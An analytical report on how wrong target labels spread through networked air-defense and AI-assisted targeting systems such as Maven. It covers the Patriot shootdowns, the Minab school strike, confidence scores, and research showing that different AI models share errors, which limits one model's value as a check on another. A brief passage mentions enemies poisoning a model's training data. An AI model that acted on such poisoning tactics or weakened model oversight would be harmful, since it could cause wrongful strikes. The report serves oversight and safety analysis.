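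There may be many more cases like these, because a crew that corrects a label in time may leave no public record, while investigators document shootdowns in detail. The known cases therefore can't show how often a second person fails. The laboratory studies are better for estimating this because researchers count both caught and missed errors, but so far they have mostly tested simpler tasks and people in no danger.

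A second person is most useful when they have different data. In the example with three operators, the display hides 5 percent of wrong labels from everyone. If one of the three also has a separate source, such as a list of returning flights or a radio link to the aircraft's controller, and uses it to catch 80 percent of those errors, the misses fall from about 5 percent to about 1 percent. Adding seven more operators who use only the display would leave the misses at 5 percent.

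A second source provides an independent check only if it does not share the fault it is meant to catch. Another console fed by the same track does not help operators catch an error in that track. Another radar may expose the error, but it cannot show that an aircraft's transponder has failed. A flight list could help with both problems, but it can be out of date, and it may make an aircraft that returns early or takes a different route look more suspicious.

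Crews can also make better use of their existing data by asking a second operator to judge a track before seeing its label. Horowitz and Kahn's participants gave their own answers before receiving advice, and they kept those answers about three-quarters of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it does not show how much answering first helped. A second judgment would also take time, so a crew could get one only for tracks that were still some way off.

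A second operator must notice a problem, explain it and get someone with authority to act. If this takes 40 seconds and the crew has 30, even a correct second opinion arrives too late. In engagements as short as the two Patriot shootdowns, a check has to be automatic or happen before the track appears.

The second person also needs a clear duty to object, and the person firing needs to expect objections. Airlines developed crew resource management for this purpose after a series of accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe it as training that helps teams use all their resources, including other crew members' opinions, and note that medicine has adopted it. On a missile crew, this might mean that a named person has to state aloud the evidence for and against the label before anyone fires. The Berlin experiments suggest that this person should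 also expect others to review their individual performance, or they may leave the checking to someone else.

Giving more people the power to stop a shot also makes the defense slower and less certain. Suppose three operators can each halt an engagement, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of real missiles. If their objections are independent, at least one of them will object to about 14 percent of real missiles. If they all made the same mistakes, they would halt only 5 percent, so independence makes this problem worse. A commander might accept this in a war like Iraq in 2003, but not on a ship under heavy attack. One compromise is to let an objection delay the shot for a few seconds while someone checks a specific fact, such as the aircraft's speed, and to let the crew fire if the check doesn't support the objection.

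## AI in the targeting pictures now being built

The Maven Smart System, an American software platform, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map and uses AI to find possible targets. More than 100,000 people use it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and that the number doubled after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

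Officials describe Maven mainly as a tool for planning attacks. Its users usually have more time to think than a Patriot crew, but they depend on labels in the same way, and machine-learning models now supply some of those labels.

### What Maven decides and what people approve

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The project's vision models find objects in images and video, and the data company Palantir builds the platform that displays the results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, describes the platform in detail but relies partly on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents. The table is based on its description.

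| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Puts imagery, video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map | Move between sources without changing systems |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around an object and labels it | Review and validate the label |
| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft and other weapons for a strike | Select the target and the weapon |
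| Strike | Shows sensor feeds of the result | Order the strike and judge its effects |
| Analysis | Language models answer questions, find patterns in detections and suggest courses of action | Decide what to do with the answer |

In live video, the yellow box evidently appears before an analyst has validated it, since the analyst has to see the box to check it. CSIS does not explain whether users elsewhere also see unvalidated labels, or whether they can tell them from validated ones. If they see both and can't tell them apart, an unvalidated label could influence their judgment before the analyst has finished checking it.

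Maven may also choose among targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritize targets in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said people still made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

The value of that decision depends on how much time people have to make it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) claimed Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The NGA oversaw Maven's vision models at the time. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each person would have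 72 seconds to check each one. The pace in Iran was slower. The United States struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 14 an hour, though it struck more than 40 an hour on the first day.

### Who shares the picture

Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS cites more than 20,000 users for May 2025. At that rate, the number would have grown to about 50,000 by January 2026, which matches Mazol's number.

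Many of these people may never handle a target. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application, and that about 5,500 of them used the system in one month. An agreement that took effect on October 1, 2026 opened the system to every Marine command, including the reserves. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, readiness and budget data among Maven's newer uses.

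The users also don't all see the same picture, because each can open an account only on networks they are allowed to use. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that overly restrictive classification significantly hindered the sharing of command data. Two staffs could therefore receive the same label for a building from a model while only one has the intelligence that contradicts it.

Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff used to move detections between such systems by hand. Ending that work removes copying errors, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice that a detection looks odd.

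In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal program with stable funding by the end of September, with the Army managing the contracts. He moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which Newsroom America reports was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November.

NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The acquisition alone does not show whether NATO's version runs the same models as the American one. If it does, American and allied staffs who agree about a target may be repeating the output of one model.

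### Joint, Air Force and missile defense systems

Maven is part of a wider effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of every service and of allies. CJADC2 is still more a goal than a finished system. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort, and the officials it interviewed did not know of anyone working on several of the main obstacles. The Pentagon has since requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related battle management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

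An older joint system, GCCS-J, displays tracks together with imagery and other intelligence, and provides missile warning, according to DOT&E.

The Air Force's projects are at an earlier stage. Defense One describes an effort to put AI into the command system of its air operations centers as "nascent". This could matter for friendly fire because the officer who commands the air forces usually also directs air defense. Osborn (2026) reports on DASH-3, a 2025 Air Force experiment, under a headline claiming that AI cut a targeting process from 10 minutes to 10 seconds. An unnamed speaker in the article says the experiment confirmed its designers' hopes about AI's readiness. Even if the headline is accurate, that figure measures only speed in a trial, and a faster process can also produce wrong labels sooner.

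In missile defense, a system called C2BMC connects satellites and radars to weapons such as Aegis, THAAD and Patriot. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, C2BMC manages tracks, directs some of the radars and passes target cues between weapons. The description doesn't mention machine learning. In spring 2025, testers used simulation to evaluate an early warning radar after an "Advanced Object Classification" upgrade. That June, a Patriot system with new software detected, classified and destroyed a maneuvering target carrying jamming equipment. DOT&E does not explain whether either classifier learned from data or follows written rules.

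The difference would affect how far the tests can be trusted. DOT&E warns that enemy missiles are changing faster than the targets and simulated threats used to test American defenses, and that there is still no accredited simulation model of Patriot. Engineers training a classifier may have to rely on simulated missiles because they have few recordings of real ones. If the same unrealistic simulation supplies both the training examples and the test, the classifier can pass the test but fail against a real missile.

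### Written rules and learned features

The Navy's CEC labels aircraft using rules that operators can usually look up on their consoles. A learned model starts from labeled examples instead. Training software runs the model on many images, compares its answers with the correct labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to make wrong answers rarer. Nobody has to specify that a missile launcher has a long tube, because the model finds whatever patterns of shape and texture best separate the training images.

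AI can improve target recognition. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that older target-recognition software, which relied on features chosen by engineers, was easily confused by weather, lighting and terrain. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, wants the military to adopt computer vision much faster.

But a learned model's errors are harder to correct. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could recommend narrower criteria for Patriot's missile classification. A learned model has no single criterion to narrow, so engineers have to collect new examples, retrain it and check that they haven't introduced other errors.

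A model can also learn features that only happen to appear alongside the target. If most training images of launchers were taken in deserts, sand may raise the score for "launcher". Deserts are reportedly overrepresented in Maven's training data, and its success rate drops elsewhere. Enemies also modify and camouflage their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of images goes out of date. Pierson complains that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining.

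For general analysis, Pierson writes, it may be enough to know that an object is a tank, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. In a war where both armies have T-72s, even correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 would not show which side it belongs to.

### What a confidence score means

A model usually attaches a confidence score to its label. In one common design, it gives each possible label a raw score z and converts the scores into percentages:

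confidence in label i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all labels j

If the raw scores are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus", the model's confidence in "launcher" is 94 percent. If further training doubled every raw score, the model would choose the same labels and make the same mistakes, but its confidence in "launcher" would rise to 99.7 percent.

The percentages also have to add up to 100 across the model's labels. A crane on a truck may look so unlike a bus or an ordinary truck that "launcher" gets most of the total. A "none of these" label helps only if the model was trained to use it in the right cases.

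A model is well calibrated if, for example, the labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Engineers can measure calibration and improve it by rescaling the scores, but the correction may not hold in a new place. Suppose a model is well calibrated on test images, half of which show launchers. A score of 95 percent on those images means odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. If only 1 in 100 similar vehicles in the war zone is a launcher, the screen would still show 95 percent for a vehicle whose correct odds are 19 × 1/99, or about 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of 16 percent.

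Pierson writes that the military has limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. An analyst may therefore see a precise score with no agreed rule for when it justifies a second look.

### Summaries and updates

Language models can add a different kind of error when they summarize reports. In an invented example, three intelligence reports mention launchers near a bridge, and all three come from the same drone video. A summary that reads "three reports place launchers near the bridge" is accurate but suggests to the commander that there were three separate sightings. A summary can also turn "possible launcher, partly hidden" into "launcher". Software can attach links to the original reports, but they help only if somebody has time to open them.

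CSIS reports that Maven's language tools had relied on a single model, Anthropic's Claude. After a contract dispute in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their military products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and would not be again. Having several models available would reduce that dependence, but if every staff uses the same model for a given task, replacing it could still change all their summaries at once.

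Stanley describes the department developing algorithms and "pushing them out". As with SIAP's shared software model, a central update to the vision models can correct an error for every user at once or introduce a new one for all of them.

An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it much worse at identifying a rare type of vehicle. Suppose ambulances make up 1 percent of the vehicles in a test set, and an update lowers the model's accuracy on them from 90 to 50 percent. That drop reduces overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so modest gains on other vehicles could still raise the total from 90 to 92 percent.

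### The public accuracy figures

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats the best-known figure for Maven, that it identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly reached 84 percent. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the corps's 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

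A single percentage does not show how many of the yellow boxes are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers and the model finds 60 of them. If it also mislabels 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles as launchers, it will draw 159 "launcher" boxes, and only 38 percent of them will be right. If a second model also finds 60 launchers but mislabels only 0.1 percent of the other vehicles, about 86 percent of its boxes will be right.

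The comparison with human analysts also leaves out the images they never review. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. A model that finds 60 percent of the launchers in every image will find far more than people who find 84 percent but have time for only a tenth of the images. This is the best argument for Pierson's proposal that machines search first and people scan by hand only when a case demands it. But the model would also mislabel places nobody had examined, and a person checking those labels would start from the model's answer.

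Most other public figures measure output. The 18th Airborne Corps's cell of about 20 people reportedly matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Neither claim comes with an error rate. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programs, perhaps because Maven was not yet a formal program.

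### The school in Minab

The best-documented misidentification in a strike involving Maven came from an old database. On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying a Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon inquiry, says 123 children were killed. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead.

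The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst had noticed some of these changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the rush to finalize targets and cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry, so these findings rest on officials' accounts. The accounts do not establish that AI chose the school as a target or that a vision model mistook it for a military building.

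Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to these accounts, the error did begin in the database. But staff had taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, and Maven was apparently not checking whether it was. After the strike, Palantir built tools to search for inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

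## What the air defense cases predict for AI-fused pictures

People can cite the Minab strike both for and against having military systems share more. Connecting the analyst's notes to the targeting database might have exposed the error, but one bad entry could also mislead everyone who relied on the database.

### Three arguments about sharing

The Defense Science Board is the main advocate of more connection. A battery crew with only its own radar can't know that an aircraft took off from a friendly base or that a control center has followed it for half an hour. The board also expected later wars to be harder than Iraq, with crews fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. AI strengthens this argument because it can compare more reports than any staff could read. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the analyst Paul Scharre expects AI to let militaries process more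 information "faster and more accurately", but warns that it can make things up. The strongest version of the argument is that only a machine can work fast enough to catch every contradiction, such as a playground on a site listed as a military facility.

The opposing argument is that a single fused picture turns a local error into a force-wide one. ARI, an American AI policy group, comes closest to this argument in a 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, warning that at the speed of AI targeting "system errors propagate faster than they can be caught". Fusion can spread errors this way even if it makes the picture more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten separate units each mislabel 1 percent of 1,000 aircraft. They produce about 100 wrong labels, but usually only one unit is wrong about each mislabeled aircraft. If a fused picture mislabels just 2 of the 1,000, the ten units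 have only 20 wrong labels in total, but all ten are wrong about the same two aircraft, so none has a reason to object.

A shared picture also gives an enemy a single target. Scharre describes how an enemy could corrupt a model's training data or plant false evidence for the model to find. A visible failure can lead a force to stop using the whole system. Scharre considers the loss of trust after the 2003 shootdowns "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns themselves, because commanders effectively took Patriot out of use.

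Hawley puts training and command first, and the U.S. Navy took a similar position in its official summary of the Gettysburg case. He points out that air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks perform reliably in complex and unpredictable conditions, and attributes this to how they are led and to a habit of wariness that Patriot units lacked. He also argues that automation often increases the skill operators need, since they have to understand the machine well enough to know when it is wrong. But he writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such a system, and that reliable supervision is in many respects an unreasonable thing to expect of them. His evidence shows that poor training makes accidents more likely, but not that good training would prevent most of them.

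### What the cases support

The table sorts the cases by which of the three failures occurred: a wrong label spread, a unit lacked information from others, or a correct view went unused.

| Case | Wrong label spread | Unit lacked outside information | Correct view went unused | Argument it supports most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | By voice, not by data link | The task force commander did; the cruiser did not | Yes, on the Sides and the Vincennes | Training and command |
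| Black Hawks, 1994 | No | Partly; the pilots' flight order lacked details | Yes, on the AWACS | Training and command |
| Joint exercise, reported 1998 (simulated airliner) | Yes, by data link | Not known | Not known | Shared error |
| Tornado, March 2003 | No | Yes | None known | Connection, then training |
| F-16 attack on a Patriot radar, March 2003 | None known | Apparently | Not known | Connection |
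| F/A-18, April 2003 | Yes, or the stations had a common-cause error | Not from each other | None known before launch | Shared error, then training |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Not shown | Partly | Yes, elsewhere in the group | Connection and training |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | None yet |

Excluding the exercise and Kuwait, there is enough evidence to classify six real incidents. Missing information played a part in at least four, and in three a correct view was available but not used. Only the F/A-18 case shows stations on a data network sharing the same mistake.

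This count supports connection and training, but it probably understates the danger of shared error, because most of these forces shared data badly, and units that receive few labels from each other can't copy many mistakes. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the stations within a Patriot battalion were well connected and reinforced each other's error. One case can't establish a trend, but it suggests that as connections improve, isolation will cause fewer errors and a larger share of the remaining errors will be common to many units.

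Better network connections may not help much when a correct picture is available but goes unused. They could show that picture to more people, but people around the Gettysburg already had it.

### How far the analogy holds

A Patriot crew had about a minute to judge the Tornado, while staff planning a strike may have hours. They can request a new satellite image or call the last unit that watched the site. The air defense cases therefore probably overstate how often planners will act on a wrong label. This advantage shrinks when a long target list leaves little time for each entry. Extra time also doesn't help when nobody is looking for the error, as with the Minab entry, which had apparently been wrong for years.

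The comparison with air defense is stronger for tasks where real targets are rare. When a model searches a whole city for missile launchers, nearly every vehicle it examines will be something else, much as friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy ones when Patriot was used in Iraq in 2003. The prediction is weaker where other intelligence has already narrowed the search, for example to a known missile base.

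The ratio can also change quickly. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, so any contact approaching the Gettysburg during a raid might well have been hostile. Once the raid ended and the strike jets turned for home, the same kind of contact was much more likely to be friendly. A model that uses the same assumptions in both periods will give misleading confidence scores in at least one of them.

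Learned models will probably make more errors in unfamiliar conditions than written rules do, and those errors will probably be harder to trace. One cause is unbalanced training images, like the desert scenes reportedly overrepresented in Maven's data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious cause, in which engineers may train a model on many climates but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the model more closely to European conditions, and it can get worse in other climates it was trained on.

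Systems that use written rules can also be unreliable and hard to explain after a failure. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. ARI writes that engineers could understand the older systems' failures afterward, but accounts of the F/A-18 case still disagree on whether the radar mislabeled the jet or tracked a phantom. Even when engineers can read the rules, they may not be able to explain a failure if nobody recorded the data that went into them.

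The variety of sources in an AI-fused picture should make some shared errors less likely. Radar interference can cause the same error in two Patriot batteries, but it wouldn't make a missile launcher appear in a photograph. This protection depends on how many sources bear on a particular label, though, and the label on a building in Maven's map may still come from a single database entry.

Users can also often look at the evidence behind an AI label. This weakens the comparison with Link 16, where a receiving crew sees an identity without the reasons for it. An analyst who opens the image may see a school. But the evidence helps only if someone looks at it, and by Riggs's account nobody checked the data behind the F/A-18's track before the launch. A user who does check can see the model's input, but usually not why it produced the label.

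### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

If one model's errors can reach a whole force, an obvious safeguard is to have a second model check its labels. The check helps only to the extent that the second model is right when the first is wrong. Researchers have recently measured this, mostly with language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from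 Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A military that buys models from two vendors may therefore be unable to use one as an independent check on the other.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The pattern has continued in newer systems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

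That correlation greatly reduces the value of a second model. If both models have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

chance that the second model is wrong when the first is = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With an error rate (p) of 8 percent and an error correlation (ρ) of 0.56, the second model would be wrong about 60 percent of the time when the first is wrong. It would catch roughly 40 percent of those mistakes, whereas an independent model with the same accuracy would catch 92 percent.

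Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 problems and were right on 90.9 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on 99.99 percent. Unanimity was still somewhat informative, since the majority was right on only 72 percent of all the problems. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but some of the problems divided people too, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable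 readings.

More varied models can be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone, because the smaller models were much less accurate. A different design doesn't guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of AI judge.

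Experiments with images are closer to what Maven does, and their results are mixed. *HiBug2* (2025) grouped images by features such as lighting and clutter, then compared the groups on which each model did worst. These groups overlapped by 86 percent for four models detecting cars and pedestrians, but by only 31 percent for three models telling bears apart. The detection result suggests that some scenes are hard for every model, though two models can struggle with the same kind of scene without making the same mistake on each object.

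Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested models that had to find the right place to click on a screenshot. Comparing GPT-6.1's answers with those of a second, cheaper model caught 61 percent of GPT-6.1's misses, while asking GPT-6.1 again caught only 17 percent. The second model also raised more false alarms. Repeating a question may reveal little because a model often repeats its errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), when two runs of one model both failed to read a sequence of eight colors from an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time.

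How a system uses the second opinion also matters. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 missed 13.7 percent of the targets. A simple vote among three different models missed 12.3 percent, and adding a step that scored and compared their answers cut this to 9.3 percent.

People may be a better check than another model on some images. *LAION-C* (2025) measured whether people and vision models failed on the same images. Scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect overlap. But the people in such a test judge the image for themselves, and an analyst who sees the model's label first may just accept it.

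None of these experiments used military imagery, so their percentages can't be applied to Maven. But they give good reason to doubt that two models that agree are independent sources. A military could measure the overlap in their errors directly by running both models on images whose contents it knows and counting how many of the first model's errors the second catches.

### Predictions that could fail

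If the air defense cases are a good guide, agreement among users of one picture should be weak evidence that a label is right. Investigators could test this by establishing which labels were right, then comparing the accuracy of labels that many staffs accepted with that of labels that few accepted. The labels compared must have the same underlying sources, because a staff that adds its own evidence is doing more than viewing the shared picture. The prediction fails if the widely accepted labels are right much more often.

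Errors should also be more frequent after software updates and in unfamiliar conditions. If 20 percent of all labels are assigned in the month after each update, well over 20 percent of the wrong labels should come from those months. Finding the same error rate in those months as at other times, or in new regions as in familiar ones, would count against the prediction.

The historical evidence for clustering is suggestive. The simulated airliner shootdown followed a change to a command system that nobody had recertified. TWZ notes that the Gettysburg fired on the F/A-18s seven days after the strike group entered the Red Sea and hours after its first strikes. Hawley saw misidentifications recur in Patriot software tests when events departed from the script. Both Patriot shootdowns happened in the first two weeks of the Iraq war, but that is weak evidence because restrictions stopped crews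 from firing afterward.

Fusion should reduce the total number of wrong labels but increase the number of units that share each one. If the total doesn't fall, the argument for connecting units is much weaker. If it falls and each remaining error still affects only one or two units, the fear of force-wide error was exaggerated.

Investigators will probably find that in at least half of serious misidentifications, someone in the force already had the correct information. That was true of three of the six incidents that could be sorted, and of Minab. A much lower share would suggest that the picture was the main problem and that better command could have done little to prevent the errors.

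The argument for training is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could give two groups of crews the same software with the same planted errors, when only one group has practiced on wrong labels. If both groups catch the same share of the errors, Hawley's explanation is much weaker.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Each label could carry a record of who or what attached it, when, and using which data and model version. A Patriot battalion that received a "suspect" label could then see that it came from one cruiser's unanswered IFF query. But the record would take up radio capacity and screen space, and a crew may not have the seconds needed to read it. Some users may also not be allowed to know that a source exists. A code showing only whether two labels share a source would avoid part of this secrecy problem.

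Displays could also count separate sources instead of the stations reporting a target. On April 2, 2003, a crew that saw three confirmations might instead have seen "three stations, one type of radar." Someone would have to decide which sources are separate, and the experiments with AI models show how easily that judgment can go wrong.

Requiring two sources before firing would let more missiles through. If a second, separate sensor detected 80 percent of real missiles in time, crews in 2003 following this rule would have let about two of the nine missiles they engaged land. A commander protecting a city might reasonably refuse the rule, while one planning a strike on a building might accept it because the strike can wait.

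Leaving some sensors out of the fused picture preserves a separate view that errors in the shared software cannot affect. This can reduce accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example of two radars, leaving out the frigate's data would increase the typical position error from 89 to 100 meters. The loss of coverage can be much larger if the excluded sensor is the only one that can detect a low-flying missile. Its crew could report the missile at once, but the track would then enter the fused picture and no longer be a separate check.

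Commanders could give each model update to part of the force first and examine the cases where the old and new versions disagree. Until every unit had the update, different staffs would have different labels for the same object, which the SIAP program spent a decade trying to prevent. Units still waiting for the update would also keep any errors it corrects.

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defenses. Five seconds might prevent an accidental launch, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired, because nothing on their display contradicted the label. ARI also proposes that vendors document a model's training data and known failures before they win a contract, which would delay purchases without taking time from crews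 in combat.

Hawley's preferred safeguard is to have operators practice on hard cases, including ones where the machine is wrong. This would require the Army to keep operators in their jobs longer.

Too many checks can defeat a weapon's purpose, as the Air Force's 2003 restrictions on Patriot did. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. For weapons that must fire within seconds, the most practical checks are those people can finish before a target appears, such as testing updates and measuring which errors two models share.
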